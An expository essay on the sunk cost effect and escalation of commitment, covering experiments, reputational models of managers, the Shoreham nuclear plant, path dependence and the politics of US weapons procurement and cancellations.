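A 2015 meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes from research on monetary sunk costs found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The typical person with high sunk costs was therefore more inclined to continue than about 69 per cent of those with low or no sunk costs. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations for using something already paid for, like a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for putting more money into a project, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

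The meta-analysis also examined what makes the effect larger or smaller. The price of a purchase affected people's use of it less as time passed. In projects that required repeated investment, the effect was larger when there were long gaps between decisions. Older people were less prone to the effect when deciding whether to use something they had bought, while familiarity with economics made no clear difference. But the results varied greatly between studies, and many of the studies of projects, like the one about the plane, mixed sunk costs with other reasons for continuing. Pooling such studies makes the average more precise but does not correct this flaw.

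Experiments with real stakes tend to find a much smaller effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sold 1,806 people tickets to a paid task, counting zeros in a sequence of digits. The buyers knew the possible prices in advance, but the computer drew a price of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 only after they had agreed to buy, so they had no reason to take a high price as a sign of a better task. Raising the price by $2 made people work 1.1 minutes longer, on a task that lasted 13.8 minutes on average. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of the average in the meta-analysis and barely distinguishable from zero.

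Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that field experiments with water purifier in Zambia, mosquito nets and extra tutorials found no effect of price on use either. They suggest that discounts partly explain this, because someone who pays less than the usual price may feel that they have gained, and so have no loss to recover. They therefore also tested an added burden instead of a discount, by varying how long YouTube viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. Across 11,328 videos, viewers who had to wait longer did not watch more overall, and many gave up before the video started.

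Some experiments have found the reverse of the sunk cost effect. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, asked participants to make an initial investment and then decide whether to invest again to continue. They did not find the usual bias, and their results suggest that people who had paid more at the start were less committed. Zeelenberg and van Dijk had reported a reverse effect in 1997, in a paper subtitled "Sometimes we have too much invested to gamble". People may become cautious after a large initial investment, which would make restraint easier to accept.

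Part of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) developed the SCE-8, a questionnaire that covers several kinds of sunk resource, including time and effort. They concluded that a single tendency lies behind people's responses to all of them. They distinguish the sunk cost effect, a pattern in behaviour, from the sunk cost fallacy, since the pattern need not involve a mistake. However, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on non-monetary costs such as mental effort mixed. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint on two experiments with a new task, also calls the behavioural evidence limited and inconsistent, in contrast to the survey evidence.

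### Sunk costs and moral judgement

Restraint is often a moral question, as when continuing would harm other people. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) tested whether sunk costs affect such decisions too, in experiments with 1,592 online participants. In one story, a researcher needs to kill 100 laboratory monkeys to finish developing a drug, but another company has just released a better and cheaper one. Some participants read that the researcher had already killed 900 monkeys, and others read that the work had not begun. A second pair of stories replaced the monkeys with pine trees.

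This design avoids the flaw in the plane study, because 100 more deaths would complete the same drug whether or not 900 had already died. Past killing still made people more willing to continue, by 0.26 standard deviations for trees and 0.68 for monkeys. In a similar story about demolishing property for a highway that a better bridge had made unnecessary, the effect was 0.36 for empty government land and 0.83 for people's homes.

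When Meyers and colleagues asked participants whether continuing would be morally acceptable, past harm also raised agreement, by 0.36 standard deviations for the monkeys and 0.31 for the homes. So people who have taken part in something harmful may come to object to it less. Past harm would then weaken a motive for restraint as well as making restraint harder to accept.

It is less clear that sunk costs matter more when the act is wrong. The difference between the moral and non-moral stories was statistically significant only for the highway, and monkeys may be worth more than pine trees, which would make the sunk cost larger. Hamzagic and colleagues found instead that the sunk cost effect was smaller when continuing harmed others. Meyers and colleagues also excluded about a third of their recruits because they failed comprehension questions, so the figures apply only to the more attentive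 participants.

### From students to governments

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers who decided alone, in a few minutes, about imaginary money. A cabinet or a board decides as a group, with advisers, and returns to the same programme year after year. Older decision-makers and real money should weaken the bias, but repeated investment in a long-running programme could strengthen it. No experiment has measured the size of the effect in a cabinet.

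The effect in these experiments is somewhere between a tenth and a half of a standard deviation, which can tip a close decision. Opponents of the Tennessee-Tombigbee canal lost the Senate vote by two votes, so a reluctance to waste money need only have swayed two or three senators to change the result. But a bias of that size probably can't keep a programme going for decades against a clear case for stopping. A lasting commitment trap needs other causes too, such as a low remaining cost, a high exit cost or political damage to whoever ends the programme.

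Other people's attitudes to waste may contribute to that political damage. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. With no prior investment, the preference reversed. When real money was involved, observers also rewarded people for continuing. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three further experiments, with 3,888 participants, that people place more trust in those who escalate their commitment. So a minister who feels no attachment to past spending could still lose standing by abandoning a project.

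## Why organisations keep failing projects alive

A manager who abandons a project can lose standing, just as a minister can, and may earn less as a result. So managers may keep a failing project going even if they don't mind waste and don't feel the need for self-justification that Staw's theory assumed. Organisations also keep projects going for reasons that don't depend on anyone's career. Reports on a project pass through people who would rather not deliver bad news, and whole departments may have little to do if the project ends.

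### What stopping reveals about the manager

Suppose a manager buys expensive production equipment and soon learns that other equipment would do the job more cheaply. Switching would save money, but the manager refuses, saying a switch would waste the investment. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, start from this example and show that refusing could be a rational way for the manager to protect their reputation.

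In their model, a manager chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions. Able managers are more likely to see at the outset which one. A manager who can't tell has to guess, and privately learns the answer partway through the work. Switching then costs something, but the gain from the better project is larger. However, only managers who guessed ever need to switch, so anyone who switches reveals a lack of foresight.

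An example with invented figures shows how this can set a manager against the firm. Half of all managers are able. Able managers have to guess 20 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, and half of all guesses are wrong. So 10 out of 100 able managers will back the wrong project, as will 30 out of 100 others. If these managers switch, employers will put the chance that any one of them is able at one in four. If managers never switch, employers learn nothing when one carries on, and their estimate stays at one in two.

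If the next employer values an able manager at $500,000 and any other manager at $100,000, and pays according to the chance that a manager is able, a manager who continues the project can expect $300,000 in the next job and one who switches can expect $200,000. Switching would make the present firm $1 million better off, and the manager would receive 5 per cent of that gain, $50,000, as a bonus. Because switching would also lower the manager's expected pay by $100,000, the manager is $50,000 better off continuing, which costs the firm $1 million.

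This example leaves out the project's results, which employers in the model can see. But even a well-chosen project sometimes fails, so a poor result damages a manager's reputation less than switching does.

Concealment pays even better if other managers are honest. If everyone who had guessed wrong switched, the managers who carried on would be 90 able ones and 70 others, and employers would offer them $325,000. The general rule compares two quantities. Let J be what the manager gains now by switching, and F(e) the future pay lost by switching when a share e of managers in that position switch. F rises with e, which gives three cases:

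- If J > F(1), every manager switches.
- If J ≤ F(0), nobody does.
- If J lies in between, managers switch with the probability e at which J = F(e).

In the example, F(0) is $100,000 and F(1) is $125,000, so the firm would have to pay a bonus of more than 12.5 per cent of the gain to ensure an honest decision. In the original model, the manager owns the first business and so bears the whole loss from continuing. An employee who bears only a small part of that loss has less reason to switch.

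This argument does not depend on the money already spent, but Kanodia and colleagues suggest an extension in which that money would appear to matter. The later a manager discovers the truth about a project, the worse it reflects on his or her foresight, and the more the firm will have spent by then. Managers would therefore be most reluctant to abandon the projects with the largest sunk costs, even though they gave those costs no weight.

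The model also implies that the problem should disappear in some circumstances. Managers have little to lose by switching if their ability is already beyond doubt, or if ability makes little difference to pay in their job. If employers could see everything the manager sees, continuing would not hide the wrong guess. *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports experiments in which such a gap in information played a key role in whether people escalated. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original model, so an independent test would carry more weight.

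Kanodia and colleagues doubt that a firm could make years of promotion decisions without breaking a promise never to hold a change of course against anyone. Even if the firm kept its word, that promise would not bind other employers.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who adjusts an investment as news comes in and wants to look like a fast learner. This desire leads the manager at first to exaggerate what he or she knows, and later to become unwilling to change the investment in response to new information.

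Suppose nobody knows the right size for a factory, and the public estimate has an error variance of 4. Each year every manager also gets a private estimate, with an error variance of 1 for able managers and 4 for mediocre ones. If they use this information correctly, able managers will typically move 1.8 units from the public estimate in the first year, and mediocre managers 1.4. In the second year able managers, who are already close to the truth, will typically move by only 0.6, and mediocre ones by 0.8. (These figures are standard deviations.) A big move therefore suggests ability in the first year but mediocrity in the second, so managers who want to look able will move too much at first and too little later.

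Prendergast and Stole's result holds even if managers value gaining reputation as much as they fear losing it. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) models a harm from exposure that depends on the fear of loss being stronger. Under either assumption, changing one's mind can be a sign of ability in jobs where able people are the ones who learn fastest after work begins. The incentive to hide a reversal is weaker in those jobs.

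### How bad news softens on its way up

In these models the manager knows that the project is failing and hides it. In a large organisation, though, the people at the top may not know. *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a doctoral thesis that reviews the research on escalation, describes subordinates who dislike bringing bad news and distort it before passing it on. Modest distortions at each stage can add up to a large one. If an engineer expects a plant to be 24 months late, and each of four levels of management cuts the figure it receives by a quarter, the board will hear of a delay of less than eight months.

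Leaders can distort the news further when they receive it. According to Rice, they tend to search for reports that support the project and read ambiguous ones as encouraging. They also blame setbacks on temporary outside causes and attack the credibility of whoever brought the bad news, which teaches everyone else to keep quiet. The managing director taught his staff the same thing when he told Peter Champion to tear up his forecast for Concorde's costs.

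A change of leadership may solve the reputation problem, because a new chief executive has no past decisions to defend. But whoever takes over would still depend for information on the people who work on the project every day, and those people have the most to lose if it ends.

### When an organisation grows around a project

An organisation that runs a long programme hires specialists, sets up departments for them and makes other plans that assume the programme will succeed. Stopping the programme then disrupts the work of many people who had no part in the decision to start it. The organisation has to pay to retrain people and redraw plans, which is a real exit cost. Other losses fall only on the heads of the affected departments, who may have a say in whether to stop.

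A project can also become part of an organisation's identity. Pan Am, an American airline that ran into financial difficulty after deregulation, sold profitable parts of the company and kept flying. A firm that saw itself only as a collection of investments might have kept those parts and given up the airline. But a company in trouble has to sell what others want to buy, so the sales alone don't prove that attachment to flying was the cause.

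An organisation's size can also help keep a failing project alive. Rice, citing research by Jerry Ross and Barry Staw, reports that an organisation with several projects can fund a failing one indefinitely from the profits of the others. Someone spending their own savings would run out much sooner.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, traced these forces through the history of one project, the Shoreham nuclear plant. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an electric utility, announced in April 1966 that it would build the plant, according to News 12's *power of the people*. Ross and Staw give the estimated cost at that time as $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and LILCO gave up the plant without ever operating it commercially. General inflation would have raised the $75 million to only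 about $290 million.

The early decisions are on record because LILCO and the state later disputed who should pay. *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, 1987) puts the first estimate higher, at $124 million for a 540-megawatt plant. LILCO's board had approved the plant in 1965 and expected it to open in 1973. Even measured from $124 million, the cost rose at least fortyfold.

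Ross and Staw tested a theory that different forces keep a project going at different times. At the start, the expected return keeps it going. When results disappoint, the managers' need to justify themselves and save face takes over, and later the organisation and outside interests come to depend on the project. Ross and Staw concluded that Shoreham supported the theory. Rice notes that the case did not fit it entirely, and that it raised doubts about whether any model could predict the order in which these forces take over.

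Optimism dominated the first stage. Patrick Halpin, who later led Suffolk County, where the plant stood, told News 12 that people saw nuclear power as the future. In 1968 LILCO's vice-president of engineering recommended deferring the project because the regulatory and economic outlook was poor, but the board approved a larger reactor of 820 megawatts instead. Construction had not begun, so the board is unlikely to have been trying to rescue past spending. The warning is also unlikely to have been softened before it reached the board, because it came from a senior officer.

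In August 1971, two weeks after a federal court ruled that nuclear regulators had to follow a new environmental law, LILCO halted engineering and procurement. It had planned to complete 80 per cent of the engineering without interruption but had reached only 55 per cent. According to the Appellate Division, LILCO did not do the studies it needed to judge whether a shutdown was wise. When planning resumed in September 1972, the main contractor, Stone and Webster, assigned new and relatively inexperienced engineers, and LILCO had lost its priority with suppliers. The pause had given LILCO a chance to reconsider the plant, but it added to the cost without leading to a new decision about whether to build.

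Construction began in June 1973 and soon fell behind. LILCO had not enlarged the building for the bigger reactor, so workers got in each other's way. The company drew up a faster schedule with two shifts a day and kept it even after the unions refused to work the second shift. Keeping a plan that had visibly failed fits Ross and Staw's second stage, although poor management could also explain it.

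In 1976 a task force of LILCO and Stone and Webster staff blamed slow work on the pipes partly on poor planning and "inaccurate controlling and reporting systems". It took over part of the reactor building and made dramatic improvements, but LILCO disbanded it that December and Stone and Webster did not adopt its methods. Within a month progress was slower than before the task force started. LILCO took over supervising construction in 1977, but its supervisors had no relevant nuclear experience and still relied on Stone and Webster's reports. A survey that year found that workers spent 21 per cent of their time on direct work, compared with an industry average of 31.5 per cent.

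Stone and Webster measured the project's progress under a cost-plus contract, which reimburses a contractor's costs and adds a fee, so it had little financial reason to report that the project should end. LILCO also had not chosen the firm at arm's length. The representative credited with winning the contract was the son-in-law of LILCO's executive vice-president, who had recommended the firm, and the board had not approved the contract beforehand.

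Outside forces dominated the last stage. In 1979, the year of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, New York's Public Service Commission began investigating the delays and rising costs. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not evacuate residents safely after an accident. LILCO meanwhile paid the Hudson Institute, a think tank, to report on what the region would suffer if the plant stayed shut. In *The LILCO/Hudson Institute Report on Shoreham* (1983), the county's consultants disputed the institute's claims about taxes and jobs.

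The commission ruled in December 1985 that LILCO had spent $1.395 billion imprudently and could not recover that money from its customers. Three dissenting commissioners would have disallowed at least $1.875 billion. But much of the spending was not yet sunk for LILCO, because the total was above $5 billion and the company could still hope to recover more than $3.6 billion through electricity rates. It would probably have had a stronger claim with a working plant than with an abandoned one.

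LILCO gave up Shoreham in an agreement with New York State, which its shareholders approved. Two decades later the plant was still standing, and Long Island Press called it a "$6 billion relic". The company had finished building it in 1984, so little more spending was needed before it could produce electricity. The decision to continue in the late 1980s may therefore have been sound for the owners, whatever the danger to the neighbours. The decisions of 1968 and the 1970s are much harder to defend. LILCO stopped because opponents outside the company had kept the plant from opening and the state could offer terms for closing it, not because its managers had recognised a mistake.

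### Evidence from many organisations

One plant can't show how common such behaviour is, so researchers have looked for organisations that make many similar decisions. In 1995 Staw and Hoang published a study of the National Basketball Association, whose teams take turns to choose new players in an annual draft. Early picks are valuable and can be used only once, so a team invests more in a player it picks early. Staw and Hoang found that players picked earlier got more time on court and lasted longer in the league, after allowing for how well they had played. They attributed this to the sunk cost effect.

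However, draft order also reflects how well scouts expect a player to perform. Suppose they expect an early pick to average 20 points a game and a late pick 10, and both average 12 in their first season. A coach who gives equal weight to the forecast and the season should expect 16 from the early pick next year and 11 from the late one. Playing the early pick more would then be sensible, even though both players have the same scoring average so far.

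The forecast should matter less with each season. If both players average 12 for four seasons, and each season counts for as much as the forecast, the coach should expect 13.6 and 11.6. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 2. Teams that still favoured the early pick as strongly as before would be harder to excuse, but they might be pleasing fans who buy tickets to see a famous name, or protecting the executive who chose the player. Protecting the executive would support Kanodia and colleagues' explanation rather than a dislike of waste.

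A 1997 study of bank loans by Staw and colleagues comes closer to testing the decision-maker's role. According to Rice, it found that banks stopped extending bad loans when the manager who had first approved them left. This is equally consistent with managers hiding their mistakes and with managers justifying the loans to themselves. But new managers have their own reason to write off old loans, because they can blame the losses on a predecessor and start with a clean record. Some of the loans they ended may have been worth continuing.

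Venture capitalists fund young companies in rounds, so they have regular chances to stop. Guler (2007) found that they became less likely to end an investment as the rounds went by, and pointed to politics within their firms and pressure from outside. This pattern could also arise without any mistake, because a company that reaches its fifth round has passed four reviews, so investors should expect to reject fewer companies at that stage. Showing a mistake would require evidence that investors kept funding companies whose expected returns no longer justified the next round.

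### The projects that firms cancel

Scholars choose cases like Shoreham because they ended in disaster, and they seldom study firms that quietly drop bad projects. Suppose 100 projects run into serious trouble. Firms cancel 90, three recover and seven become famous failures. A book about those seven would give the impression that organisations can't abandon troubled projects, even though they cancelled 90 of the 100. Readers would probably hear the three recoveries described as examples of perseverance.

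Hindsight makes the choice of cases worse. Rice complains that escalation researchers have not adequately defined success, failure or even commitment. Unless they define failure in advance, they can easily call a project "failing" from the date of its first warning, though many successful projects have had warnings too.

Researchers can also miss cases of persistence. Kanodia and colleagues point out that if a manager continues a project to conceal a mistake, researchers should learn of it only when exposure no longer threatens the manager's reputation, for example because the researcher has promised anonymity or many years have passed. Projects completed at a loss may never be recorded. We therefore can't infer from the famous cases how often firms persist, and the true rate could be higher or lower than those cases suggest.

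American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, many before construction began. LILCO was one of the utilities that cancelled. In 1973 it proposed two reactors of about 1,150 megawatts each at Jamesport, also on Long Island. It shelved the plan in the late 1970s, after opposition to Shoreham had grown, and gave up the site in 1980 while construction at Shoreham continued. Facing opposition to nuclear power, LILCO dropped the plant it had only planned and kept the one it had partly built. But a company that ignored sunk costs completely could have made the same two decisions, because nearly all the costs of the Jamesport reactors were still ahead.

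## How spending creates political defenders

When LILCO gave up its Jamesport reactors in 1980, it had no construction workforce there to object. A planned programme has supporters who hope to gain from it. Once work begins, it also has employees, suppliers and towns that would lose income they already receive. The politicians who set the next budget need these people's votes. So past spending can raise K, what the decider loses by stopping, even if nobody involved minds wasting the money already spent.

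### From a budget to a constituency

According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the main contractor on a weapon tries to spread subcontracts so that more politicians have a reason to support the weapon, whereas a commercial manufacturer buys parts from whoever offers the best value. The B-1 bomber eventually provided work for about 5,200 companies in 48 states.

Each person who gains from such work gains a lot, while each taxpayer pays very little. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and is worth $700 million to the country. Stopping it would leave 150 million taxpayers $2 better off each, after subtracting the value they would lose. If 10,000 employees each had to take a job paying $20,000 less, they would lose $200 million in total, so the country would still be $100 million better off. But each employee has 10,000 times as much at stake as a taxpayer, and is far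 more likely to write to a member of Congress. The American Prospect (2001) describes the same imbalance in defence, where the Americans who would benefit most from cuts, through better public services, take no part in the debate about security.

A little algebra shows why it helps to spread the work. Let a programme cost C and have a value V, both shared equally among N districts, and let the contractor divide the work equally among m of them. If a legislator counts each dollar spent in the district as a gain of λ dollars, a legislator whose district has some of the work will support the programme when

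V/C + λN/m > 1.

The US House of Representatives has 435 districts. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and is worth nothing. If 218 districts, a bare majority, share the work, each receives about $4.6 million and pays about $2.3 million in tax. The programme passes if their legislators value a dollar of local spending at more than about 50 cents. If all 435 districts share the work, each gets back only what it pays, and the programme fails unless legislators value a local dollar at more than a dollar. The contractor therefore does best by spreading the work across only a bare majority of districts, unless voters notice the jobs but not the taxes, in which case spreading it more widely is safer.

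The beneficiaries may not need a majority of districts if their representatives sit on the committees that draft the budget. Legislators with a defence plant at home have good reason to seek those seats, and the Cato Institute reports that experts on Congress call the defence panels "constituency committees". In this way, one year's spending influences the next year's decision. Two Mississippi committee chairmen gave the Tennessee-Tombigbee canal the same advantage.

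### Pierson on increasing returns

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains why a constituency like this may grow stronger over time. A process has increasing returns if each step in one direction makes further steps that way more likely, because the current course becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives.

Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first five draws are all red, six of the seven balls are then red, and the urn will probably stay mostly red. The same five draws would matter much less later. If the urn already held 50 balls of each colour, they would leave it only 52 per cent red.

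Pierson takes four causes of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. A weapons programme can have all four. The factory already exists, the workers have learned the job, other forces have bought equipment that fits the weapon, and suppliers invest because they expect more orders.

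Pierson argues that politics adds to these effects. People in authority can use their power to change the rules in their favour, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused a bad result, and no rival government stands ready to take over a badly run programme. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, dismissed the long-term financing problem of Social Security, the state pension system, as "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Whoever changes course suffers politically now, while a successor usually gets the benefit.

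Pierson avoids the term "sunk costs" for all this, because on his account earlier choices have changed what the present options are worth.

To show that organisations persist, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or 0.5 per cent for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. But persistence is weak evidence of increasing returns, since an association may last simply because people still need what it offers.

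The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that path dependence matters only if somebody could have known of a better path and chosen it. In such cases, they argue, investors will usually finance the better path. Pierson replies that politics has no equivalent of investors who profit from looking ahead.

The theory fits weapons programmes less well than constitutions or pensions. A pension law stays in force until somebody repeals it, but an American weapons programme needs new money every year, so Congress can end it by doing nothing. In practice, however, the committees put the money in a large bill, and opponents need a majority to take it out. Pierson also accepts that governments can sometimes force a change of path, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, but doubts that they often will when switching is expensive.

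Spending can also create opponents, as it did among Shoreham's neighbours, so an account that covers only defenders is incomplete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of some gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, which include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, such as people organising against the technology.

### Kurth and the follow-on imperative

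Pierson's theory implies that the same bad news should do less damage to a programme the later it arrives. The political scientist James Kurth made a more specific prediction about which company would get the next contract and when. He named this pattern the "follow-on imperative" in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972) and explained it to Congress in September 1977, in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977).

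Kurth identified nine major production lines in the American aerospace industry. Whenever one was about to run out of work, he said, the Defense Department gave it a contract for a new weapon that was technically better than the old one but structurally similar. A bomber factory would get a contract for another bomber whether or not the country still needed bombers. Kurth also described bail-outs, such as the F-111 fighter-bomber contract, which he thought General Dynamics needed to avoid bankruptcy after its heavy losses on the Convair 880 airliner in the early 1960s.

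The theory doesn't protect any particular weapon. The government can cancel one easily enough if it gives the same factory something else to build.

In 1977, four production lines were about to run out of work, and Kurth predicted what would happen to each. Comparing those predictions with what has happened since is a fair test of his theory.

| Production line | Work that was ending | What Kurth expected | What followed |
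|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell | B-1 bomber | Partial compensation from the space shuttle | Shuttle work, then a revived B-1 |
| Boeing | Minuteman III missile | Pressure to award it the MX or the cruise missile | Won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | Changes to C-5A and C-141 transports | Pressure for schemes such as firing missiles from the C-5A | Lengthened the C-141 fleet, then built 50 new C-5s |
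| Vought | A-7 attack aircraft | Pressure to allow exports, perhaps to Pakistan | No sale to Pakistan and no major new aircraft |

Three of the four production lines received substantial new work of much the same kind. Lockheed-Georgia lengthened the C-141s even though Kurth had advised Congress against it. But the defence budget rose steeply in the early 1980s, when most aerospace companies could expect new orders, and this build-up would have produced some of these results without any imperative. Boeing also had to beat General Dynamics for the cruise missile contract.

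The Pentagon can also have a sound reason to keep a production line open, because a team of engineers is hard to reassemble. Jacques Gansler, a defence analyst who testified alongside Kurth, thought this reason was insufficient because the big contractors had more capacity than the country needed, even for a war. He said the government had created "barriers to exit" that kept them in business. He also noted that one department specified the products, provided the financing, judged the claims and bought nearly everything.

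In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations of weapons decisions under three presidents. His own earlier theory, the follow-on imperative, explained many of them, but not the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Strategy and bureaucratic interests were more plausible causes of that decision, and he concluded that no single theory was enough.

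### Adams and the iron triangle

Kurth's theory does not specify who does the persuading. Gordon Adams, an analyst at a research group called the Council on Economic Priorities, studied eight leading contractors, including Boeing, Northrop and Rockwell. He described an "iron triangle" of contractors, armed services and legislators, with people and money moving between them and outsiders shut out. The contractors had offices in Washington, donated to election campaigns, hired former officials and had seats on the committees that advised the government.

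The armed service, legislators and contractor backing a weapon each have something the others want. The service can vouch for the weapon's military value, the legislators control the money, and the contractor can mobilise voters. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, describes how contractors bring their workers, their subcontractors and the communities around their plants into the campaign. In the mid-1970s, when support for the B-1 bomber was weakening in Congress, Air Force officers and managers at Rockwell, the plane's manufacturer, secretly ran a lobbying campaign together from the Pentagon.

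Adams's account implies that a weapon is likely to survive if the three partners agree to keep it, even when it no longer has a military purpose and its factory could get other work. It also implies that a split between the partners would put the weapon at risk.

Sometimes, however, support from Congress and contractors is evidently enough to sustain a programme when the Pentagon does not want more of it. *Politics and Procurement* (Davis, 2014), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, examines how Congress made the Army buy Abrams tanks that it had not asked for. Two Pentagon reviews in 2005 and 2006 found no need for more than 180 C-17 transport aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Talent Continues Fight for C-17* reports that Senator Jim Talent of Missouri gathered support from both parties for raising the number to 222. The Air Force eventually received 223.

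Davis blames Congress for most of the trouble. He argues that legislators disguise local economic interests as concerns about national security and the industrial base, and that the Pentagon's own procedures are designed to remove any service's bias. The joint campaign for the B-1 is a reason to doubt that those procedures always succeed.

### Spending early so that nobody can stop you

So far the constituency has been a by-product of the spending, but people can also spend deliberately to create one. Pre-emptive spending means committing money early so that others will be unable or unwilling to stop the project later. The nuclear executive who wanted new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed had this in mind. He reasoned that if nobody would abort a $2.5 billion plant, no administration would abort a $200 billion national investment. The journalist Mark Dowie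 published the full remark in 1981, and Arkes and Blumer reprinted it.

Arkes and Blumer call it irrational to continue a project because of money already spent, but a builder who spends early to win approval can succeed even against a regulator who ignores sunk costs. Suppose a plant costs 10 to build and, once finished, will be worth 6 to the public after subtracting the risk. A regulator who decides before construction should refuse, because the public would lose 4. If the builder has already spent 5, finishing the plant costs only another 5, so a regulator who looks only at the future should approve it. The builder needs to spend only a little more than 4 before the regulator decides. To deter other builders from doing the same, the regulator would have to turn down some plants that are worth finishing.

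A builder can also get the same result by signing contracts with heavy cancellation penalties, which make it more expensive to quit, or by hiring people in many districts, which makes it politically harder. Governments constrain their successors in similar ways. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians often protect an agency from future opponents by creating structures "that even they cannot control".

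Pre-emptive spending is also a gamble, because the builder loses everything spent so far if the authorities refuse anyway. The Shoreham plant, for example, was completed but never operated commercially. The executive's own plan came too late, since American utilities ordered no more reactors for about three decades after 1978. The gamble is more attractive when others will bear part of the loss, as electricity customers may when a utility's project fails.

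Most early spending is honest, since a company may start quickly because delay is expensive, because it learns by building or because a rival is close behind. The order and timing of the work can show whether a company instead meant to pre-empt a decision, but the amount spent can't. An honest builder would normally start with the questions that are cheapest to answer and most in doubt, such as whether the site is suitable, whereas a builder who wants to pre-empt a decision has reason to pour concrete before answering them. Speeding up when a hearing is announced and slowing down if it is postponed would be strong evidence of that intent. So would paying extra for work the schedule does not yet require, or hiding work from the people entitled to object.

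Internal documents are even better evidence, and the executive's remark is unusually explicit because it links the timing of construction to the opponents' ignorance. But it comes from one unnamed man, so it shows only that somebody in the industry thought this way, not that the industry carried out the plan.

A map showing subcontractors in many states is weak evidence that a contractor spread the work to win support in Congress. An aircraft needs thousands of different parts, and a company that never thought about Congress would still buy them in many states. The map suggests intent only if the contractor turned down better or cheaper suppliers to add congressional districts.

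### Do contracts change votes?

If the theory is right, legislators whose districts receive more of the work should be more likely to vote for a programme. Several political scientists who tested this on major weapons found little or no effect once they allowed for legislators' general views. Bernstein and Anthony (1974) studied Senate votes on the anti-ballistic missile system and found that ideology mattered far more than economic benefits to a senator's state. Lindsay (1990) reached a similar conclusion about votes on strategic weapons in both chambers.

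Simply comparing the votes of legislators from districts with and without contracts would overstate the contracts' influence. Suppose that 90 per cent of hawks and 20 per cent of doves vote for a bomber, whether or not their districts would build it. If 80 per cent of the legislators from districts with contracts are hawks, compared with 40 per cent of the others, then 76 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second will support the bomber, a gap of 28 points even though the contracts changed nobody's vote.

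Controlling for legislators' ideology can hide a real effect of contracts on votes, however. A district that has depended on defence work for 30 years may elect hawks for that reason, so contracts may influence votes partly through ideology. Researchers also usually measure ideology from voting records, which include votes on defence. When a weapon has suppliers in 48 states, few senators have no stake in it, so researchers have almost no comparison group.

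The influence may also come before any recorded vote, when a committee drafts the budget or a minister decides not to propose a cut. These studies are therefore good evidence against the claim that legislators simply vote for their district's contracts, but weaker evidence about the committees, where Adams's triangle would have most of its effect.

### Three programmes that governments cancelled

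The B-1, the A-12 and the Superconducting Super Collider all had powerful defenders and billions of dollars behind them, and all three lost.

President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 on 30 June 1977, after the government had spent what Kurth called "several billion dollars" on it. The Air Force had wanted 244 of the bombers, at roughly $100 million each. Carter chose instead to arm the older B-52s with cruise missiles. The House had backed production days earlier, but early in 1978 it agreed to withdraw money for two more aircraft. The bomber's constituency had failed to save it, and Rockwell laid off thousands of workers.

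But Carter had not ended the research. The four prototypes stayed available for flight tests until 1981, which preserved the design and kept part of the team together. That October, President Reagan ordered 100 of a modified version, the B-1B, in a programme that cost about $28 billion. Earlier spending had made the bomber quicker and cheaper to revive than a new design. Reagan had also been elected on a promise to rebuild American forces, and he increased spending on many weapons that had never been cancelled. The contractors' lobbying may have helped, but the change of president is enough to explain the timing. The constituency theory alone can't explain why the same companies and districts lost in 1977 and won in 1981.

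The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy. It was late, overweight and over budget when Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled it in January 1991. The government had already paid the two companies about $2.7 billion. They wanted relief from their fixed-price contract, which made them responsible for much of the overrun, but Cheney refused to give them the sort of bail-out Kurth described.

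Three things made this easier. The programme was largely secret, so its supporters could not campaign for it in public as they had for the B-1. Cheney could end it without a vote in Congress. And because he cancelled it on the ground that the contractors had defaulted, the government could demand about $1.35 billion back instead of paying compensation. However, the dispute lasted until 2014 and ended in a settlement worth only $400 million to the government.

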